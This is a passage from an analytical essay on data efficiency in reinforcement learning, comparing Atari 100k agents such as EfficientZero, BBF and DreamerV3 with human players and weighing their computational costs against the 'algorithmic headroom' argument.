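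Replay accounts for most of the early progress. Making more updates per step was enough for Rainbow to match SimPLe, and resets then let SR-SPR make far more updates without overfitting. A larger network brought the next large gain, but only when combined with the other changes in BBF. On its own, it made SR-SPR worse.

Predictive learning signals have the strongest evidence behind them of the ingredients that model-based agents introduced or share. EfficientZero, BBF and both Dreamers lost much of their performance when these signals were removed. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that careful value learning can replace them, at least on Atari 100k, so they are probably a good way to learn from little data, but not the only one.

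The evidence that planning helps is weaker when data is limited. Deep search roughly doubled MuZero's score in experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, but that was with plentiful data, and BBF equalled EfficientZero without any search. The best sign that search still helps is EfficientZero V2's higher scores, but its developers also changed several other things. Search probably contributes more in games like Go, where looking ahead matters more than in Atari.

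This weakens the case for world models more than the case for headroom. Agents with quite different designs reached the human reference within a few years of each other, mostly by combining modest changes, as we would expect if such improvements are fairly common. However, the two largest model-free gains came from bigger networks and more updates per step of real experience, both of which increase the computation per step. The premise is therefore only partly independent of hardware, because the algorithms made the extra computation useful but still needed it.

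## Comparisons with human learners

Ye and colleagues claimed that EfficientZero reached super-human performance after two hours of play. They compared it with one person, a professional games tester whom DeepMind employed for its work on DQN. The first premise of the headroom argument, that agents have matched human data efficiency on some tasks, depends on how well this tester played and on how much of a person's skill at a new game comes from what they already knew.

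### The tester's scores

The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. The human score is the average score across those rounds. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at normal speed and without sound, and could not pause the game or reload a saved position.

Researchers have kept using the same human scores. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015), which evaluates an improved DQN, lists the same human scores as *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a much stronger agent. EfficientZero's normalized scores for Alien and Breakout are also based on them. The tester's two hours of practice are close to the 1.85 hours of play that Atari 100k allows, so a normalized score of 1 on that benchmark looks like human-level data efficiency.

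The tester was much better at some games than at others. In Boxing the tester scored 12.1 points, while the strongest agents score the full 100. In Breakout the tester scored 30.5 and MuZero 864, which is the score for clearing both of the game's walls. On the human-normalized scale, a perfect result in Boxing is worth

(100 − 0.1) / (12.1 − 0.1) ≈ 8.3

and MuZero's Breakout score is worth 29.9. In Bowling, where the tester scored 160.7, MuZero's 260 is worth only 1.7. Breakout and Boxing are two of the three games that supply about half of EfficientZero's mean, so the mean is high partly because the tester was weak at them. And with only one tester, nobody can say how far another person's scores would have differed.

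Agents also have a physical advantage. A person can press the fire button about ten times a second at most. An agent that acts every four frames chooses 15 times a second, and the emulator pauses for each choice, so the agent has no reaction delay.

### World records

Good human players do far better than the tester. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected the world records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records. On the usual scale, where the tester scores 1, the records have a median of 44 and a mean of 993. Rainbow's published scores after 200 million frames have a median of about 2 and a mean of about 8.

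Toromanoff and colleagues proposed replacing the tester's score in the formula with the record. On that scale, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. They then retrained Rainbow under stricter rules. The emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent got no signal when it lost a life, and it had to choose among all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones. The median fell to 2.6%, and Rainbow beat the record in one game. An agent that matched the tester would score about 1/44 of the record in a typical game, or 2.3%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same case with records for all 57 standard games, and argues that agents were still far from superhuman.

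World records are an extreme standard in the other direction. A record is the best game any registered player has ever had, and some took several hours. Researchers usually stop an agent's test game after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on the time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a 30-minute limit then gives six times the score of a 5-minute limit, which is what the tester had. Neither game is in Atari 100k, so the time limit probably has a smaller effect there.

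The tester's scores are a better yardstick for data efficiency than records of how good people can get, because they at least come with a fixed amount of practice. But "human-level" on this scale means the level of someone who started playing the game that day, which is far below expert play.

### How fast people learn Atari games

The tester's score, taken after two hours, does not show how much of that time the tester needed to reach it. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) measured the whole learning curve. Each player, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to play one unfamiliar Atari game for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. They earned $2, plus up to $2 more for good scores.

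Tsividis and colleagues chose two games in which people beat Double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of DQN, and two in which DDQN beats people. The first pair was Frostbite, with 71 players, and Venture, with 18. The second was Amidar and Stargunner, with 19 players each. They found that:

- People scored above random play within the first minute.
- In every game except Amidar, they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes.
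- In all four games, they passed within a few minutes the scores that DDQN reached after 46 and 115 hours of play.
- In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed DDQN's score after 920 hours.

If people can reach the tester's level in 15 minutes, an agent that takes two hours is about eight times slower. This probably overstates the gap, because Tsividis and colleagues plotted each player's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average. Still, the players seem to have learned most of what the tester knew in a fraction of the time. At 15 minutes, an Atari 100k agent has taken only 13,500 of its 100,000 steps, so a comparison at that point would favour people much more than the usual one at two hours.

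Tsividis and colleagues then looked for the source of this speed in Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to collect material for an igloo. One group played a version in which blurring made the birds, fish, crabs and clams unrecognisable. Another read the game's original instruction manual first, and a third watched a video, 86 seconds long, of someone else playing well. The table gives the average score in each player's first game:

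| Group | Players | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Blurring made no significant difference. Tsividis and colleagues explain that knowing what a bird is helps little, because the game's birds push the player around and real birds are too light to do that to a person. People who read the manual or watched the video got a first score that normally takes about five minutes of play to reach. Copying could explain the video's effect but not the manual's, so Tsividis and colleagues suggest that people build a mental model of how the game works and use it to play. EfficientZero scored 296 in Frostbite after two hours, slightly less than people averaged in their first game without any help.

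### Removing what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of prior knowledge more thoroughly in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, and take a key to a door. The only reward comes at the door. They then changed the game's appearance but kept its layout, rules and shortest route to the door the same.

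For each version they recruited 120 people on Mechanical Turk, and nobody played more than one. The players heard nothing about the goal, and they had up to 30 minutes. The averages were:

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textured like the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
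| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the object cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes.

General assumptions mattered more than specific facts. People did worse when they couldn't assume that distinct objects are worth visiting, or that things that look alike behave alike, than when they couldn't recognize a key or a spike. The specific facts mainly helped people guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

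Plain blocks more than doubled the playing time in Dubey and colleagues' platform game, while blurring had no effect in Frostbite. These results are compatible because the blurring left the water, the ice floes and the igloo clearly visible, and players could learn little about how to score from the animals' identities. In the platform game, players who recognise a key and a door can infer the whole plan. Both experiments fit the view that players rely mostly on broad expectations about objects, and that specific knowledge helps when the game follows real life.

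With every object cue hidden, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. Many others quit, so Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average is probably too low because of the people who quit and the time limit.

To check whether the same changes might simply have made the screen harder to process, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game, since the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. The agent got a bonus for reaching situations it could not predict, which helps when rewards are rare. Plain blocks, decoys and the textured background made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed almost twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the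 same pattern detectors everywhere in the image. Even an agent that starts with random weights therefore has some prior knowledge built into its design.

In a similar small game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. If hiding every cue slowed people down elevenfold there too, as it did in the larger game, they would need about 33,000 actions, and the agent would still need 120 times as many. This is only a rough estimate. Even with every object cue hidden, people could still expect things to fall and the arrow keys to work as usual, and the agent was not designed to make good use of stored experience. The estimate nevertheless suggests that visual cues explain a large part, but not all, of the gap between people and the agents of 2018.

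Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### EMPA

If prior knowledge is what makes people learn fast, an agent with similar knowledge should learn about as fast. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents such an agent, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA). EMPA is built on the assumptions that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some objects move by themselves and may chase or avoid others, and that other events happen only when objects touch. It learns which rules hold in a particular game.

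EMPA does not see pixels. At each step it receives a list of the objects and their positions, and of which ones are touching. It treats each possible set of rules as a hypothesis θ and scores it by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) · p(θ)

EMPA assigns more probability to sets of rules that predict the observed events. The prior p(θ) is the same for every set of rules, so EMPA's advantage comes entirely from the kinds of rules it can represent. A collision, for example, can have one of only 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying an object or bouncing it back. EMPA also assumes that the same collision always has the same effect. If the player touches a red block once and dies, EMPA can discard every set of rules in which red blocks are harmless.

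This makes learning fast even though the number of possible games is huge. With ten kinds of object, Tsividis and colleagues count more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ sets of rules. Identifying the right one takes log₂(3.6 × 10³⁷) ≈ 125 bits, which a few dozen well-chosen collisions could supply. EMPA therefore plans its exploration to cause contacts between kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, even if it has to cross the whole level. To win, it simulates the most probable set of rules and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with extra credit for reaching subgoals and moving closer to them.

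Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with people on 90 games. They made these by varying 27 base games, which are simpler than Atari games but often have rarer rewards. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules and different layouts. Each of 300 people played six games, which gave 20 players per game. Every object was a plain coloured block, for people and agents alike, and the colours were random, so nobody could guess that yellow meant a key. They measured learning efficiency as

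κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In the puzzle game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA and the median person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so at 1,000 steps κ for both is 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and won no more. If the count stops at its last win, its κ is 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,500 times lower.

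EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two thirds of the 90. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random actions, EMPA failed many games completely, about as often as DDQN.

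The gap to DDQN and Rainbow is weak evidence about newer agents. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, while both agents are still acting at random, and Tsividis and colleagues did not use the low-data settings with which Rainbow matched SimPLe. They say they included the agents only to show how much human-like learning could gain, not as serious rivals.

People who argue about algorithmic headroom disagree over what EMPA shows. Some take it as direct evidence that people learn quickly because of their priors. In their view, an agent with suitable assumptions can learn at human speed using ordinary Bayesian inference and search, without any undiscovered learning algorithm. Others reply that EMPA is not a deep learning system, so it is not evidence about why neural networks need so much data or how much better they could get.

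The objection is right about deep learning. EMPA does support the narrower claim that the right priors are sufficient for fast learning in games like these. But its priors fit the test unusually well, because it describes games in a subset of the language their programmers used to write them, an advantage people did not have. Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match the agent's assumptions less closely, and they expect that systems with less built-in structure could also reach this level.

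### AXIOM

EMPA is given its objects. *AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, describes an agent that finds objects in the pixels itself. It has no neural network and no replay buffer. It sorts pixels into objects by colour and position, groups the objects into types, and learns a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share. It also learns which motion and which reward follow when objects come near each other. When the agent sees something that its model can't explain, it adds a new component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components that do the same job. It chooses actions by simulating their outcomes and scoring them on both reward and information about how the game works.

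The developers made ten new games for it, with plain coloured shapes and a budget of 10,000 steps, a tenth of Atari 100k's. They compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3 over ten runs. The figures are total rewards over all the steps:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
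| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM has the highest average in six games and ties for the highest in two. It is behind in Cross and Drive, although the text of *AXIOM* says that it equals or beats both rivals in every game. Its lead in Impact is well within the variation between runs. Its lead is large in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, which is evidence that assumptions about objects reduce the experience an agent needs, even when it starts from pixels.

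AXIOM's benchmark suits AXIOM, as EMPA's games suit EMPA. The developers designed games in which objects follow smooth paths and rarely interact, as AXIOM assumes. They have not tested it on Atari, and they name the hand-made priors as its main limitation. They say that people can solve the games within minutes but give no human scores, so the results do not show whether AXIOM learns as fast as a person. One variant uses a fixed interaction distance between objects, which the developers tuned for each game, and it did better in most games. Extra knowledge about a game again reduced the experience needed, but people had to supply it.

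### Two readings of a human-level score

These studies can make EfficientZero's result look more impressive. The tester had a lifetime of experience with objects, falling things and probably many other games before getting two hours of practice, while EfficientZero started with random weights and had 1.85 hours of play. When the paper appeared, some commentators concluded that if EfficientZero could match such a person in 14 of 26 games, it must be learning more from each hour of play than the person did, and that its algorithm might do much better still with a good prior.

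The agent started with some built-in help, since its designers chose a convolutional network and Atari test setups often include further hints, such as the signal for a lost life that Toromanoff and colleagues removed. But this is far less than the prior knowledge that the players in Dubey and colleagues' study had.

The other view is that the comparison is weak evidence about learning, because people and agents earn their points in different ways. EfficientZero's largest wins are in games like Breakout and Boxing, where quick, exact responses matter most and the tester scored poorly. Its worst defeats include Private Eye, where it scored almost nothing but a person can guess that a detective should look for clues. Atari 100k does not include Montezuma's Revenge, which requires the same kind of exploration. Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 standard games, including Montezuma's Revenge, but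 only after vastly more than two hours of play.

The second view explains the scores more convincingly. An agent with faster reactions can equal the tester's score while having learned less about the game, so equal scores after equal time do not show equal data efficiency. The 15-minute learning curves also suggest that people are well ahead early on. The first premise of the headroom argument therefore holds only in a weak form. In about half of Atari 100k games, agents earn as many points as a casually practised person does with the same playing time. That playing time excludes replayed and imagined steps, and including them would make the agents look much less efficient.

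The first view still has a point about headroom, because prior knowledge must have a source. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have some notion of objects at about two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Abilities that appear earlier mattered more in their game. Evolution may supply the earliest ones, but children seem to learn many of the rest from ordinary experience before they play a video game. If so, current agents lack a way to gather general knowledge from varied experience and apply it to a new game, and learning each game faster from scratch would not provide it. A fair test would give an agent years of other experience, then measure its performance in the first 15 minutes of an unfamiliar game.

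## What the savings in data cost in computation

EfficientZero learns each Atari game from 1.85 hours of play, but its training takes more than eight hours on four GPUs. The third premise of the headroom argument is that gains in sample efficiency also save computation, or would at a larger scale. If an agent only replaces data with computation, its scores are much weaker evidence of how good learning algorithms can get.

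### Training costs on Atari 100k

Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero takes 7 hours on four GPUs to train for 100,000 steps. Schwarzer and colleagues, who developed the model-free BBF, report about 8.5 hours and add that EfficientZero also needs about 512 CPU cores. The two times agree if the 7 hours cover 100,000 training updates, because the full schedule has 120,000 updates and would take 8.4 hours at that rate. Four GPUs running for 8.5 hours use 34 GPU-hours.

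Lu and colleagues timed five world-model agents on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Schwarzer and colleagues give times for BBF and two earlier agents on shares of an A100, a faster data-centre chip. The last column spreads each total over the 100,000 steps of play:

| Agent | Hardware | Hours per game | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per real step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | One RTX 3090 | 4–4.5 | 4–4.5 | 0.15 |
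| BBF | Half an A100 | 10 | 5 | 0.18 |
| STORM | One RTX 3090 | 5–5.5 | 5–5.5 | 0.19 |
| SR-SPR | A quarter of an A100 | 24 | 6 | 0.22 |
| TWISTER | One RTX 3090 | 10–11 | 10–11 | 0.38 |
| Simulus | One RTX 3090 | 23–25 | 23–25 | 0.86 |
| EfficientZero | Four GPUs | 8.5 | 34 | 1.2 |
| IRIS | Half an A100 | 168 | 84 | 3.0 |
| DIAMOND | One RTX 3090 | 145–150 | 145–150 | 5.3 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the chips and settings differ. Hafner and colleagues, for example, list only 0.1 GPU-days for DreamerV3, or about 2.4 hours, but they used an A100 and half the replay ratio of Lu and colleagues' run. The large differences are real. DIAMOND uses about 30 times as much GPU time as BBF and has a clearly lower interquartile mean. It trains its policy on full images generated by diffusion, whereas DreamerV3 trains its policy only on predicted compressed states.

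Heavy computation also weakens the evidence, because it makes it harder to do enough runs. Agarwal and colleagues consider up to 100 runs per game necessary for a dependable median. At 100 runs per game, BBF would take about 13,000 GPU-hours over the 26 games, and DIAMOND would take about 380,000, or 44 years on one GPU.

### Computation per real step

A large cut in data can bring a much smaller cut in computation. Ye and colleagues say that MuZero, the agent they modified, needs 64 of Google's TPU chips for 12 hours to learn one Atari game. According to Dorner, it processes 20 billion frames in that time, which is 5 billion steps. For the two agents, the chip time per real step is

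MuZero: 64 × 12 × 3,600 / 5,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00055 seconds

EfficientZero: 4 × 8.5 × 3,600 / 100,000 ≈ 1.2 seconds

If we treat a TPU and a GPU as equal, EfficientZero used 50,000 times fewer steps than MuZero but only about 23 times fewer chip-hours, so it used about 2,200 times as much computation per step. MuZero also reached far higher scores, so even the 23-fold saving does not compare the two at equal performance.

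Researchers had little reason to use fewer steps because emulators were fast. DQN took 9.5 days to train, and Dorner calculates that MuZero, less than five years later, processed frames 1,900 times faster.

Most of EfficientZero's computation goes into searching old positions again. Each training update draws 256 stored positions, and the agent runs a new 50-simulation search for 99% of them. Since each simulation predicts one new step, training involves at least

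120,000 × 256 × 0.99 × 50 ≈ 1.5 billion predicted steps

or about 15,000 for every real one. The true number is higher, because the agent also searches to compute its value targets, which Ye and colleagues say doubles the cost of this stage.

DreamerV3 predicts fewer steps. Its replay ratio counts how many stored steps it trains on per real step, and it imagines 15 steps onward from each of them. At the ratio of 128 that Hafner and colleagues used for Atari 100k, that makes 128 × 15 = 1,920 imagined steps per real step. In Minecraft, where the ratio was 32, it makes 480. The last column converts the predicted steps into playing time at the game's normal speed:

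| Agent and game | Real play | Predicted steps per real step | Predicted play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, Atari | 1.85 hours | 150 | 12 days |
| DreamerV3, Atari | 1.85 hours | 1,920 | 5 months |
| EfficientZero, Atari | 1.85 hours | At least 15,000 | At least 3 years |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | 58 days | 480 | 76 years |

These steps are short branches from real situations, and many of them are nearly the same. Three years of them are therefore much less useful than three years of varied play, but the agent still has to compute every step.

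BBF chooses its moves without predicting any steps ahead. It replays about as much stored play as EfficientZero, so search probably accounts for most of the difference between BBF's 5 GPU-hours and EfficientZero's 34. Network size does not explain the difference, because BBF's network is larger. It has about 39 million weights, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, whereas Ye and colleagues call EfficientZero's network tiny. They cut the dynamics network from MuZero's 16 residual blocks to one and found that the small network was enough for so little data.

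### Buying data efficiency with computation

Hafner and colleagues tested the exchange of computation for data directly by training DreamerV3 at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million weights, on one DMLab task and on Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft. They kept the learning rate, batch size and all other settings the same. Larger models scored higher and needed fewer real steps to learn the task. Raising the replay ratio also reduced the number of real steps needed.

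Enlarging the model and raising the replay ratio both require more computation. The largest model has 33 times as many weights as the smallest, and each update takes roughly 33 times as much arithmetic. Doubling the replay ratio doubles the number of updates. One DreamerV3 update covers 1,024 stored steps, so at a ratio of 32 the agent makes one update for every 32 real steps, or 3.1 million over its 100 million steps of Minecraft. At a ratio of 64 it would make 6.3 million.

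The total cost of training is roughly

computation ≈ D × σ × c(N)

where D is the number of real steps, σ is the number of updates per real step, and c(N) is the cost of one update for a network with N weights. Raising σ saves data whenever D falls, but it saves computation only if D falls by a larger factor than σ rises. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 steps at one update per step, and 70,000 at two. The second setting uses 30% less data, but its 140,000 updates take 40% more computation.

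*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found this trade-off between data and computation in three algorithms on simulated control tasks. The combinations of data and computation that reach a given level of performance lie along a curve, and σ sets the position on it. The curve is regular enough to predict how much data an agent will need if it gets more computation, and vice versa. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds network size and examines how to split a fixed budget between a larger network and more updates. It also lets the user set how much computation a unit of data is worth. That number is small for an Atari emulator and large for a robot, so the best setting for one can be wasteful for the other.

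More computation does not always reduce the amount of data an agent needs. On both sets of robot-control tasks, DreamerV3's smallest model did as well as the standard one with 200 million weights. Hafner and colleagues varied the model size and replay ratio on only two tasks, so their results show that more computation can reduce the data DreamerV3 needs, but not how much computation a given saving requires in general.

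BBF's developers ran it for a million steps at 2 updates per step, which takes 2.5 times as much computation as their standard run of 100,000 steps at 8 updates. The longer run matched the score that Rainbow reaches after 20 million steps. Researchers with less computing power tend to choose the lower ratio even when they care about sample efficiency. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* used 2 updates per step throughout for this reason, although it states that its agent should do better with more.

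### Gains that save both

An agent can also improve by needing both less data and less computation, which is algorithmic headroom in the strict sense. BBF improved on IRIS, a world-model agent from the year before, in both respects. At 2 updates per step, BBF passed IRIS's final score after 50,000 steps, half of IRIS's experience. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' timings, that takes about 0.6 GPU-hours, compared with 84 for IRIS.

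BBF tied with EfficientZero using at most a quarter of the computation in Schwarzer and colleagues' comparison. SPR and SR-SPR explored by adding random noise to the network's last layers, which made each pass through the network take 2.5 times as much computation. Schwarzer and colleagues removed the noise, with no significant effect on the score.

A newer comparison outside Atari supports the same conclusion. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the model-free agent MR.Q and the model-based Newt on five groups of tasks, with 10 million steps each. MR.Q, which learns structured descriptions of its situation from the data but does not plan or simulate, reached higher scores much earlier in training time. Together with BBF, this suggests that predictive learning signals add little computation to a world-model agent, while planning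 and simulation add a lot.

Two other savings are less clear than they look:

- DreamerV3 and VPT each trained for about nine days in Minecraft, DreamerV3 on one GPU and VPT on 720. But DreamerV3 played a simplified version, so the 700-fold difference partly reflects an easier game.
- *SpeedyZero* describes a version of EfficientZero that trains 14.5 times faster and reaches human-level Atari scores in 35 minutes with 300,000 samples. It does this by dividing the work among many processors and using larger batches, which shortens the wait without necessarily reducing the computation.

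The third premise is therefore true of some gains and false of others. BBF's better network design and training schedule reduced the computation needed to reach a given score. Extra replay, larger Dreamer models and EfficientZero's search improved data efficiency by using more computation. None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a modern language model, so any claim that the savings would last at that scale is an extrapolation.

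### Would human-level learning need more computation?

The 2026 LessWrong post on dissolving the sample-efficiency gap argues by extrapolation that most remaining gains will require more computation per real example. World-model updates, imagined sequences, search and replay all add computation in this way. Language-model training has been moving in the opposite direction because text is abundant. Training four times on the same text lowers a model's error almost as much as training once on four times as much text, but developers usually find new text more worthwhile.

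The post describes one method that saves data but uses more computation, and another that saves both. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones, then used it to generate extra training text from the same collection. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would bring, but finding the related documents and writing the new ones took a lot of extra computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on patterns from grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and the model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The post's author expects gains like this to become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones.

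The post applies the same reasoning to the brain, which has about 150 trillion synapses. By its rough estimate, that is 15 times as many as the largest AI models have weights. Larger networks need less data, as the Chinchilla scaling law describes for language models:

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A developer with a fixed amount of computation balances N against D. A brain gets only a lifetime of data, so evolution could improve it mainly by making N very large. On this view, people learn from little data partly because they have enormous networks. But increasing N does not change the B/Dᵝ term, so size alone cannot compensate for very little data.

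The author concludes that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer GPU can supply, so controls on large computing clusters will stay relevant. The author is much less sure about running such a system after training.

Steven Byrnes replied that his forecast of training on one gaming GPU rests mainly on his estimate of the brain's own computation. He accepts that a brain could be a huge network that learns from little data because of its size, but he doubts it, citing differences such as the brain's ability to keep learning throughout life and the structure of the cortex. So evidence that EfficientZero uses more computation to learn from less data counts against one possible argument that human-level AI needs little computation, but it mostly doesn't affect Byrnes's own argument.

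The inference that most remaining gains will require more computation because these did is also weaker than the post suggests. It assumes that the field is already close to the best possible trade-off between data and computation. Within about a year of IRIS, BBF used less than a hundredth as much computation on Atari, and also less data. Progress may slow later, but nothing in these experiments indicates that it is about to.

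### Does imagined experience count?

Byrnes also objects to counting only real steps when comparing agents with people. His example is AlphaZero, which he says trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and had played the rest inside a learned model, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person who plays chess in their head is not paying much attention to anything else, so for people, imagined experience mostly takes time away from real experience.

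Whether to count imagined steps depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer with a slow or fragile robot cares about real steps, so EfficientZero's 100,000 is the right number. A comparison of how efficiently an algorithm and a brain learn should also count imagined steps. This adds three or more years of predicted play to EfficientZero's total, while the human tester's two hours of practice left no time for anything comparable.

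Another participant suggested that the brain might run unconscious simulations much faster than real time. People can plan in large chunks, such as "get to the airport", without simulating every movement, so a few simulated steps could cover hours. Byrnes found this implausible but did not explain why. If the suggestion is right, the brain's simulated experience could be large too, and the gap between people and agents would be smaller than Byrnes thinks.

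### How much data people get

Another explanation in the post for human efficiency is that children receive far more data than they read and hear. It estimates that the eyes send about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits to the brain by the age of 12, roughly 15 times the information in the text used to train a leading language model. Byrnes answered that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as everyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, although he had not checked the figure and says how to calculate it is disputed.

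With that share, a blind child would get less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of the size of the text corpus instead of 15 times its size. Abundant sensory data could then hardly explain why people learn so well. But the post assumes that the other senses together might supply about as much data as vision. A blind child would then still receive far more data than a language model, and Byrnes's example would be much weaker evidence. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how to measure touch, hearing and the sense of the body's position. Under either estimate, prior knowledge from evolution could also explain part of the blind child's success.

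### EfficientZero's small network

The writer Gwern Branwen looked at EfficientZero itself and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the LessWrong post. EfficientZero had matched human sample efficiency with a tiny network and about a day of GPU time, without earlier games to learn from or a lifetime of prior knowledge. Some people think human-level intelligence needs five to ten orders of magnitude more computation, and Gwern wondered what the brain could be doing with it. If a small network can learn Atari from as little play as a person, those estimates may be much too high.

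BBF strengthens the hardware part of this argument, since it got a similar score with about a seventh of the GPU-hours. The part about human sample efficiency is weaker, because matching the tester's score does not show that an agent learned as fast as the tester.

Another commenter compared EfficientZero's network to an insect's brain, just big enough for one Atari game, and estimated that its planning takes more than 10⁸ times as much computation as running the game. Modelling the real world well would take a far larger network, and a search as extensive as EfficientZero's would multiply the computation again. The comparison is crude, because a learner does not need to simulate everything in its surroundings and BBF shows that it can often do without search. But Gwern's inference is still weak in one respect, because the small network was enough for games that ran on a console from 1977.

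## The rate of improvement and whether EfficientZero was a sudden jump

The headroom argument treats the ease of past gains as evidence of future ones, so it matters how quickly and steadily sample efficiency has improved. A steady trend gives some reason to expect further gains, while a single jump in an area where few people worked gives much less.

### Doubling times up to 2020

Dorner measured the trend by fixing a score and tracking how much experience agents needed to reach it. For Atari, the targets were the median scores over 57 games of four model-free agents from 2015 to 2017. Dorner read the number of frames that each agent needed from published training curves, noted the lowest number so far at each publication date, and fitted an exponential curve to those records. A paper that failed to beat the record still added a point at the old record, so the fit reflects periods of stagnation.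 Dorner did the same for simulated robot control:

| Task | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari, DQN's score | 11 months |
| Atari, Double DQN's score | 10 months |
| Atari, Dueling DQN's score | 15 months |
| Atari, C51's score | 18 months |
| Robot control from joint readings, 10 targets | 5–24 months, average 11 |
| Robot control from images, 12 targets | 4–9 months, average 5 |

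The number of frames needed to match DQN halves every 11 months, and Dorner's alternative ways of fitting the curve give between 8 and 12 months. The estimate for C51 is much less stable because the record changed only once in three years. It ranges from about one month, based only on the papers that set records, to 43 months, based on all the time up to August 2020.

Over the same period, the largest Atari projects went from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, doubling every seven months, so their data use grew faster than their sample efficiency. Dorner later remarked that sample efficiency seems to have attracted more interest only from late 2019.

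Sample efficiency can improve greatly just because researchers start to focus on it. Rainbow dates from 2017, and retuning it for small budgets in 2019 made it more than ten times as sample-efficient on the Atari 100k games. Dorner expects diminishing returns from such tuning and notes that good settings often do not carry over to new problems. A trend that spans 2019 therefore reflects both better algorithms and a change in researchers' goals.

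The trends also cannot last. For one walking task, simple extrapolation predicts that within six and a half years an agent will score 400 out of 1,000 after a single step of experience, which is almost certainly impossible.

### The Atari 100k medians

Dorner's study ended before EfficientZero. On Atari 100k, the medians of the agents that mark the main steps are:

| Agent | First published | Median | Compared with the row above | Months since the row above |
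|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | March 2019 | 0.144 | – | – |
| SPR | July 2020 | 0.415 | 2.9 times | 16 |
| EfficientZero | November 2021 | 1.090 | 2.6 times | 16 |
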